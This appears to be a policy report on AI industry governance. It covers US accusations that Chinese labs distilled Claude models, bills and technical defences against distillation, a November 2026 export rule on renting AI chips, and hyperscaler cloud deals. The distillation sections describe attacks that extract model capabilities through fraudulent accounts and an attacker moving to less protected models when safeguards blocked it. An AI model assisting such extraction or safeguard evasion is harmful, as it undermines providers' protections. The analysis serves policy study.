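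The most serious claim about Moonshot is that it extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a senior White House official had already made the same accusation in July. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3 by about 21 July. That left Moonshot roughly six weeks, and a US government order kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three of them. Six weeks is enough time to adjust a nearly finished model, especially for a company that already collects Claude's answers in bulk, but not to build one from scratch.

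Anthropic's own report, published two days after the advisory, gives this claim little support. It found that most of the requests Moonshot forwarded in one ten-day period went to Opus, another Claude model. The only distillation case involving Fable that it mentions is an attempt by Zhipu, which Zhipu abandoned because of the safeguards. The government may have other evidence, but its entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot don't explain how it traced the queries to either company.

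The agencies also inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. Heavy use shows only that the companies find distillation valuable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which strongly favours action against the laboratories, had acknowledged months earlier that the public record did not show how much any one of them depends on distillation. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, judged the benefits very uneven. They can be large for a skill that a laboratory has no good way to train on its own, but most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data.

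### The Chinese replies and the charge of hypocrisy

Beijing and Chinese laboratories have dismissed the accusations, as Just Security noted. In September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper, DeepSeek responded in more detail to an earlier version of the accusations. DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If that is all that happened, it matches the case Henderson and Lemley described, in which customers post outputs and a third party copies them. Such copying would not explain the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic later reported.

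Critics in the United States instead accuse AI companies of a double standard. Henderson and Lemley observed that companies that trained on content scraped from others now want to prevent others from doing the same to them. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's February accusations alongside the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay authors over pirated books.

The comparison is partly fair. Both practices involve automated copying on a huge scale, often against the stated wishes of whoever runs the service. The alleged distillers used worse means to get access, allegedly including stolen credit cards, whereas most scraped websites were open to everyone. But what they took probably had less legal protection, because novelists own the copyright in their books and Anthropic probably owns no rights in Claude's answers.

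A claimant's hypocrisy is rarely a legal defence. American courts can refuse some remedies to a claimant who has acted wrongly, but normally only if the wrong concerns the same dispute. Anthropic's arguments against Reddit could do it more harm, because if California's courts accept that copyright law displaces Reddit's ban on scraping, a distiller could cite that ruling against Anthropic's terms.

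### Bills, trade restrictions and technical defences

The main bill in the US Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later. The vote was 43 to 0, according to the bill tracker The Lobby (2026), which lists passage by the full House as pending. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill.

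As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks" and foreign networks that sell them fraudulent accounts. The department would publish the attackers' names. The bill would then allow, but not require, the president to freeze their property in the United States and ban dealings with them.

The April text defines an attack as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to train or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or break the provider's terms against training on outputs. Congress could reasonably punish the first two regardless of what is in the contract. The third condition lets each company decide what counts as an attack when it writes its terms.

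The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that supports the bill overall, objected in July that the definition relies too heavily on terms of service. A French student who paid for Claude in her own name and trained a small rival on its answers could count as a foreign attacker, although sanctions against her would be absurd. Henderson and Lemley wanted statutes to replace private terms, but this clause would give those terms state backing.

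The definition may also miss SenseTime's purchases, because it requires "querying" and SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's queries. The provision on account networks covers foreign companies that supply access, but it does not clearly cover vendors that only sell transcripts.

The bill would also require officials to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need an export licence to receive American goods and technology. The vote would cover only attacks that take place after the first assessment ends. That assessment may take 180 days and the vote is due by day 210, so it could cover only one month of attacks. The 2026 campaigns could lead to sanctions under the bill but would not trigger a vote.

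Officials can add companies to the Entity List without a new law, and Just Security proposed this as a first step, followed by financial sanctions. But listing has not stopped distillation so far. The Commerce Department listed a SenseTime subsidiary in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, and both companies appear in Anthropic's September report. A listing makes it harder to buy chips, which distillers need to train the student model, but it does not stop a reseller in another country from opening an account. Stronger sanctions would make American firms more reluctant to deal with the laboratories, but they would also cause trouble for American companies that have built products on freely available Chinese models.

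A bill that Representative Whitesides's office announced in *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* would help AI developers defend themselves by letting them share more information about attacks. Companies that exchange details of suspicious accounts now worry that antitrust authorities could treat this as collusion. According to Just Security, narrow sharing would probably be lawful, but cautious company lawyers will limit it until the authorities confirm this.

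In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* on another proposal, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, develop guidance on countering distillation. The guidance would not penalise distillers, and it would be most useful to smaller providers that lack investigators like Anthropic's.

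Technical defences have produced the clearest results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, cites early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), links the drop to limits on access to Claude's reasoning and says distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic already showed users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and required some suspicious customers to prove their identity.

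A cut of that size would be impressive, but it would still leave between 1.5 and 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, and the upper figure is close to the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. The estimate also depends on what Anthropic can detect, so it would leave out a distiller that has learned to look like an ordinary customer.

Some distillers will respond to safeguards by switching to other models. When Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu, its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they thought those models had weaker protections. One provider's safeguards can therefore shift distillation to another provider, which is a good argument for letting providers share information.

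Defences can also affect honest customers. The agencies advised companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the data is worth less. A company that wrongly suspected a hospital or a software firm would be selling that customer worse answers without saying so, and the customer would be unlikely to notice.

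## The 2026 US rule on rented AI chips

Distillation gives a laboratory training data, but the laboratory still needs chips to train the student model. Since October 2022 the United States has required an export licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company could still rent those chips from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The rental contract was lawful, and neither side had a reason to refuse it. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now covers the larger rentals.

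### How renting escaped export controls

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, restricted chip shipments to China. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' own data centres in other countries. But a Malaysian company could still buy the chips without an export licence, install them near Kuala Lumpur and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

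BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. This made sense for most customers, who received the results of their calculations but no hardware or software. But the result of AI training is the model, so a Chinese developer could rent 5,000 chips for three months, download the finished weights and get most of the benefit of owning the chips.

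Renting became a major source of compute for China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide, along with the weights of some closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits, and countries under a US arms embargo could get almost nothing. Most other countries could each import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, unless a buyer obtained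 special approval. This cap would have limited how many chips their data centres could rent out.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. For the next 18 months, companies could not be sure which parts were still valid, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) noted. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule.

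### What the November rule requires

The new rule controls chips according to how they will be used, rather than treating a rental as an export. Anyone who exports a covered chip or server, or passes it on abroad, needs an export licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).

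Morrison Foerster describe several provisions that make this harder to avoid:

- Linked data centres count as one. These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.
- Later changes of use count. A data centre that bought its chips for Japanese customers needs an export licence before it gives Chinese companies access above the threshold. This applies to whoever has the chips by then, even if they took no part in the original sale.
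- A covered American chip stays covered inside a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value.

The second provision does what a sales contract cannot easily do. Nvidia could make its first buyer promise not to rent the chips to Chinese companies, but privity would make that promise hard to enforce against the chips' third owner.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. A seller that never asks who will use 10,000 chips therefore takes a considerable legal risk.

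A separate part of the rule requires an export licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly. Stan also notes that the rental control exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

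Data centre operators that were already providing significant compute to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain an export licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". That penalty works only against operators that want more American chips, but nearly every large one does. US officials therefore have leverage over foreign companies. European regulators had no such leverage over Clearview, which had nothing to lose in Europe.

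### The threshold in chips and days

TPP measures a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic. It equals the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations.

Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia's data sheet also lists 1,979 trillion, but the official definition of TPP excludes that figure because it assumes the chip skips zeros. The lower figure is consistent with a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which lists the H200 among chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100.

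Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips. How long would they take to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk?

1. At peak speed, 760 H100s perform 760 × 989 trillion operations, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ per second.
2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40% utilisation, the rate falls to 3 × 10¹⁷. This is a realistic figure, since Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model.
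3. Dividing 10²⁵ by 3 × 10¹⁷ gives 33 million seconds, or about 385 days.

The same calculation for two newer Nvidia chips, again with 16-bit training:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Days for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,800 | 760 | 385 |
| B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | 333 | 385 |
| B300 | 2,250 trillion | 54,000 | 222 | 580 |

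The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, but a customer can rent fewer than half as many, so the time stays the same. The B300 takes longer because Nvidia designed it to be especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which is mostly useful for running finished models. The definition uses whichever precision gives the highest TPP, so the B300's 4-bit speed reduces the number of chips a customer can rent, even if the customer trains in 16 bits.

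Lower precision can also shorten the customer's training time. On H100s, 8-bit training could cut the 385 days roughly in half if it ran just as efficiently. DeepSeek, which used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work, reported that training V3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At that rate, training would take about five months on 760 chips.

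The threshold therefore allows much useful work, including a training run like V3's, but it blocks the largest runs. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, which would take 760 H100s more than 50 years. The effect of a fixed threshold will also change as training methods improve. If developers learn to train equally good models with a tenth of the computation, the same 760 chips could train them in a tenth of the time.

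### Why chips are easier to control than data

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that four features make compute a good target for governments. It is detectable, because large data centres need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip. It is quantifiable, for example by TPP. Only a few companies can supply it. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them.

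Scraped text has almost none of these features. Once a scraper has copied the repair forum, the forum's owner cannot keep the file from the next buyer, and a thousand people can train models on it at once. By contrast, while 760 H100s are being used for one training run, nobody else can use them for another.

Groups of chips near the threshold are much harder to detect than the largest data centres. Manufacturers usually put eight H100s in a server, so 760 chips fill 95 servers and use a little over a megawatt with cooling. They would fit in one room of an ordinary commercial data centre, and a satellite could not distinguish them from a bank's computers. Officials also lose track of chips as they pass from Nvidia to a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company, so the small number of suppliers helps officials most at the first sale.

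### How cloud providers would check customers

BIS cannot watch every rental, so companies have to do most of the checking. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and chip factories to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on the customers' direct and indirect ownership (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

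For a cloud provider, this means finding out who owns each customer and adding up the compute it provides to the covered ones. Suppose a Malaysian provider rents out B200s to four companies:

| Customer | B200s rented | TPP | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese games company | 150 | 5.4 million | Yes |
| Beijing start-up | 100 | 3.6 million | Yes |
| Japanese carmaker | 1,000 | 36 million | No |
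| Malaysian software company | 120 | 4.3 million | No |

The two covered customers together use 9 million TPP, so the provider needs no export licence for these rentals. In March a Chinese group buys the Malaysian software company. This raises the total to 13.3 million and puts the provider over the threshold, even though it has rented out no more chips. (This assumes that all covered customers of a data centre count together, which is how the rule's wording reads.) Checking customers only on the day they sign up is therefore not enough.

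Providers can easily add up a customer's compute because they already measure usage for billing, but identifying the customer's real owner is harder. A customer can register in Singapore, appoint local directors and hide its owner behind a chain of companies. Money-laundering laws have required banks to look for hidden owners for decades, and banks still miss many of them. A small cloud company would have less experience and a strong incentive to accept a plausible answer from a customer who wants to spend $50 million.

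The provider doesn't normally have to inspect the customer's work, since the test is where the customer has its headquarters. But the exemption for recommendation systems depends on how the chips are used. A Chinese shopping site could rent 5,000 chips to suggest products during the day and train a chatbot on them at night. To detect the training, the provider would need some view of the software, which its customers may reasonably regard as confidential.

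The Commerce Department had proposed more direct checks in January 2024, which would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. The Biden administration left office without completing the proposal. The November rule relies on control over the supply of chips, which also gives it influence over non-American providers.

Chip sellers have already gone further than the rule requires. In late November they told neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) that they would not supply companies that rented capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Before the rule, Nvidia's partners faced a quota requiring 51% non-Chinese use, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for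 China* (Downing, 2026). A provider could have met that quota while renting nearly half its chips to Chinese companies.

The sellers could have imposed a complete ban at any time, since neoclouds depend on them for chips, but they had no motive to, because Chinese demand helped sell chips. The new rule gave them one by making a careless sale legally dangerous, but it also made them overcautious. For example, a Thai neocloud that rents ten chips to a Chinese university is far below 12,000,000 TPP, but may now have to end that contract to get its next delivery.

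### Megaspeed and the diverted chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, is the best-known test of the old rules. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia. At $50,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that would buy about 240,000 chips.

American officials suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes a different suspicion: that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access. When *The New York Times* reported on the company in 2025, Nvidia replied that it had found no sign of diversion and that Megaspeed ran a small commercial cloud, as the rules allowed.

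Sending the chips on to China without an export licence was already illegal, but renting them out from Malaysia or Indonesia was generally legal, so even a thorough investigation might have found nothing to punish. Under the November rule, Megaspeed would need an export licence for chips shipped to any of the five listed countries, because it has no American parent. It would also need one for chips it meant to rent to Chinese companies on that scale, wherever it installed them.

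This would give officials a chance to ask questions before the chips left. An application for tens of thousands of chips from a young company with few known customers ought to attract attention. But officials would still depend on what the applicant told them. They could approve chips for a real data centre, and the owner could secretly move some of them a year later. BIS has few inspectors abroad, and checking serial numbers in thousands of servers is slow.

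The number of chips that have reached China in this way is uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research company SemiAnalysis, estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. The estimate relies on SemiAnalysis's own data, and nobody can count smuggled chips directly. High prices are at least consistent with a large illegal market. Downing reported in early November that a rack of B300s sold for $2.8 million on the black market.

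The rental control does nothing about chips already in China. The 1.5 gigawatts can't be compared directly with the Institute for Progress's 7%, because the first is an amount of power and the second is a forecast share of China's total advanced compute. If the forecast is roughly right, though, rentals mattered more than four times as much as smuggling, and they are easier to stop because the provider has a known address and wants more chips. A ban on renting may also make smuggling more profitable.

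### Splitting a training run between data centres

A developer could try to stay under the threshold by renting from several providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of five companies in five countries, each provider would supply 11 million TPP, which is under the threshold. Together the 3,500 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 84 days at 40% utilisation, or 105 days if the distance between sites reduced their speed by a fifth.

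Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips exchange updates after every step. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets groups of chips at different sites work separately for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry that in under three minutes, which is a small delay if the sites exchange updates every few hours.

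The start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train a model with ten billion parameters across three continents. That run used less than a hundredth of 10²⁵ FLOP, so it does not show that the method works as well for the largest models. Other parts of modern training are easier to divide between sites. When a model learns by attempting problems and having its answers graded, separate sites can generate the attempts and send back only text.

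The rule includes linked data centres, clearly to cover this case. Five sites that exchange updates for one model arguably "share resources", even if different companies own them. But each provider sees only a customer with 700 chips and some encrypted internet traffic, and has no way to learn about the other four sites. If the customer also uses five company names, even a provider that asks may not discover the plan.

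Detecting a split run would require someone to combine the providers' records. Providers could report every large rental to BIS, which could then look for customers with the same owner. This would catch careless developers, but it would also require foreign companies to give the US government a list of their customers. For now, splitting a run slows it somewhat and means the developer has to manage five contracts, which is probably acceptable for 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 146,000 H100s, or 209 sites of 700 chips, which would be very difficult to organise and even harder to hide.

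### Objections from industry and China

Industry's most immediate complaint is cost. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. It also reported that Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks had put related loans on hold. Delayed deals could still go ahead, so the final cost may be much lower if BIS approves export licences quickly.

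Companies also object that they relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions when they built data centres for Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster called the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and suggested that companies challenge the threshold and the treatment of linked sites. The objection about reliance is fair for past conduct, since companies shouldn't be punished for following published advice. It is less persuasive against future restrictions, because Congress and the press had discussed the rental gap for years, and investors could see that a government that restricted sales might also restrict rentals.

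The way the government made the rule is also open to criticism. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it as an "interim final rule", which took effect before the public could comment. Comments close on 19 January 2027. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributed the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign long rentals and providers time to stock up on chips, which is a reasonable argument for speed. But officials with less experience of export law were more likely to leave terms unclear, and companies respond to unclear terms by refusing customers the rule permits.

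Nvidia has long argued that controls push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips and so weaken American companies. That argument is strongest for rented chips, because they stay outside China, the provider can switch them off, and the developer remains dependent on Nvidia's software. But switching off the chips does not take back a model the developer has already downloaded. AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training their models in China and running the finished models overseas. If so, the rule would increase demand for Chinese chips, though enough of them would have to be available.

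China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule disrupted Chinese companies' normal trade with other countries and went against what the US and Chinese presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

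The complaint about jurisdiction has some substance. A Malaysian company may now need the US government's permission to serve a Chinese customer from a building in Malaysia, under a contract that Malaysian law allows. The United States can answer that it is only setting conditions on the supply of its own technology, and that Malaysia is free to use other technology. The conditions work because there is no equally good alternative. China's objection carries less authority because China has its own export controls on rare earths and in October proposed new ones for AI technology.

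China threatened countermeasures but had taken none over the rule by late November. On 24 November it extended a pause on restrictions that would have kept gallium and other critical minerals from American buyers. A researcher at its commerce ministry told The Straits Times that China was being patient while the US decided what it wanted. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips, so ending the pause could do real damage. That risk may discourage the US from enforcing the rule strictly.

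### Who gets the chips instead

The rule reduces China's access to compute but does not specify who should get more. In the five listed countries, it clearly favours American companies. Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company each order 5,000 B200s for neighbouring sites in Johor. The seller can ship Microsoft's order immediately and report it. The Malaysian company has to apply for an export licence and wait, while paying interest on an empty building. If its bank will not lend until the licence arrives, the company may sell the site, perhaps to an American company.

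A security argument for the difference is that US officials can question Microsoft's managers, inspect its records and fine it more easily than they could a private company abroad. Microsoft must also obey the rental control, which has no general exemption for American companies. But a Malaysian company with a good record and no Chinese customers must wait for BIS to review its application before either fact counts in its favor, and the delay strengthens firms that already own much of the world's advanced compute.

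American companies may have a further advantage when they rent out chips inside the US. The rental control applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, and Wiley describes it as covering "certain foreign data center activities". A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia never leaves the country, so a Chinese customer could apparently still rent it. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that Nanos and colleagues expect to advance, would give BIS explicit power over remote access. For now, the rule may move some Chinese customers from Malaysian providers to American ones, although the large American clouds may turn them away to avoid political trouble.

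Smaller developers elsewhere could benefit for a while. Data centres that lose Chinese customers will have idle chips, which a start-up in Jakarta, for example, may be able to rent cheaply. The benefit will last only as long as the existing chips remain useful, because local providers need export licences to replace them.

BIS could reduce the harm to small buyers by exempting small orders. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries import about 1,700 H100s a year without an export licence. That limit is too high here because it is more than twice the rental threshold. A limit of 100 chips a year would be enough for many universities and start-ups, and a smuggler who wanted 10,000 in a year would need a hundred separate buyers.

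## Cloud and chip deals between the largest AI companies

The American companies that the export rule favours already own most of the world's AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. They gained this share mainly by spending more than anyone else. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also signed contracts that tie AI developers to their clouds.

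### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, more than any other company. About three quarters of that is on TPUs, chips that Google designs itself. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia, which gets about half of its data-centre revenue from its four or five largest customers, according to Nvidia disclosures cited by Epoch AI.

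The companies that develop leading models often rent their computing power. The table uses estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Mostly whose chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent's |
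| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent's |

OpenAI used about 17 times as much compute as two years earlier. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

Most AI compute probably goes to users other than the top developers, according to Epoch AI, but the top developers' share could become much larger within a few years. These developers can expand without leaving others short while chip production is rising fast and they use a modest part of it. If they come to use most of it, each new cluster they build will take chips that others would have had.

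The hyperscalers' capital spending suggests that they will stay ahead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put that spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and projected $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Fortune reported that by October, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These sums also cover buildings, power equipment and, at Amazon, warehouses.

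Whether this counts as high concentration depends on the market. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, and US merger guidelines treat a market with a total above 1,800 as highly concentrated. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) puts worldwide cloud market shares at 28% for Amazon Web Services (AWS), 21% for Microsoft's Azure and 14% for Google Cloud. The squares of these three shares add up to 1,421 (784 + 441 + 196), and the many smaller companies probably add too little to bring the total to 1,800.

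The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) covered a narrower market: rented processing, storage and networking in the UK and the European Economic Area. AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of it, so the two alone add between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Neither calculation isolates the chips that train AI models.

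### From Amazon to Anthropic and back

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, according to press reports cited in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission. The money moves roughly like this:

1. Amazon pays Anthropic $4 billion and receives shares, reportedly without votes.
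2. Anthropic pays AWS an average of $800 million a year, which AWS books as cloud revenue.
3. Suppose AWS spends 65 cents to provide each dollar of service, which is close to its overall margin in recent years. Serving Anthropic then costs it $2.6 billion and leaves a profit of $1.4 billion.
4. After five years Amazon is $2.6 billion out of pocket and owns shares that it nominally bought for $4 billion.

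In effect, Amazon bought much of its stake with computing time. FTC staff call this "circular spending". They studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and found cloud commitments of this kind in them. They noted that circular spending may reduce how much a cloud company can lose on its investment.

The revenue is real, since AWS runs the chips and Anthropic trains models on them. But if Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose a large customer and its investment at the same time. The commitment also keeps other clouds from winning any of the first $4 billion. Even if a rival offered the same service for 20% less, Anthropic would still owe AWS that money. A small cloud company would struggle to copy the arrangement, because it must pay its electricity bill every month and cannot wait years for shares to gain value.

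As the deals have grown, cloud companies' investments have covered a smaller share of what AI companies commit to spend with them. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon's new money could cover at most a quarter of that commitment, so most of the spending has to be funded by Anthropic's customers and other investors.

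### Microsoft gives up exclusivity

Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025 a right of first refusal replaced the exclusivity. If Oracle, for example, offered OpenAI a new data centre, Microsoft could take the business by providing the capacity itself. Such a right deters rivals even when Microsoft doesn't use it, because preparing a large bid is expensive and the bidder may only be setting the price for Microsoft.

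The two companies have rewritten their agreement twice since then. This report takes the later terms from Microsoft (2026), and the earlier ones from The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products and licensing.

| Term | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cloud purchases | $250 billion commitment to Azure; no right of first refusal | Azure remains the "primary" cloud |
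| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined milestone | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Where OpenAI can sell its products | Microsoft had exclusive rights to sell the models | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue, until the same milestone | The same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |
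| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from products it resold | None |

OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, including ChatGPT subscriptions, until the payments reach a cap. The news site index.vn puts that share at 20%. Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth $135 billion in October 2025, roughly ten times what it had invested. The stake probably made it easier for Microsoft to give up exclusivity, because it now profits as a shareholder when OpenAI sells through Amazon.

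The companies negotiated the change themselves, without an order from any authority, after OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained in an April memo that the partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers. This is good evidence that a private deal can become less restrictive when one party finds that the restriction hurts its business.

The end of OpenAI's exclusive deal with Microsoft did less for smaller cloud companies than for the largest ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) gave Amazon as an example of the rivals OpenAI could now deal with. Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that also expanded an existing $38 billion contract with AWS. CoreWeave, a much younger cloud company, also rents chips to AI developers, so newcomers can enter the market when demand exceeds what the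 largest companies can supply. But most of the business that leaves one of the largest cloud companies seems to go to another.

### Nvidia's investments and reserved chips

Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips, directly or through a cloud. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies replaced that plan in February 2026 with a $30 billion investment. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity running on Nvidia chips from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anthropic therefore pays Microsoft, which spends part of the money on Nvidia hardware.

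Large customers can also reserve capacity before others can rent it. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 new chips. A large developer offers $2 an hour per chip for three years and will pay whether it uses them or not. Twenty start-ups would pay $2.50 an hour, but only when they need the chips, which is 70% of the time. Over three years, the developer's offer would bring in $526 million and the start-ups' offer $460 million. To match the developer's offer, the start-ups would have to pay about $2.86 an hour, 43% more than their much richer competitor.

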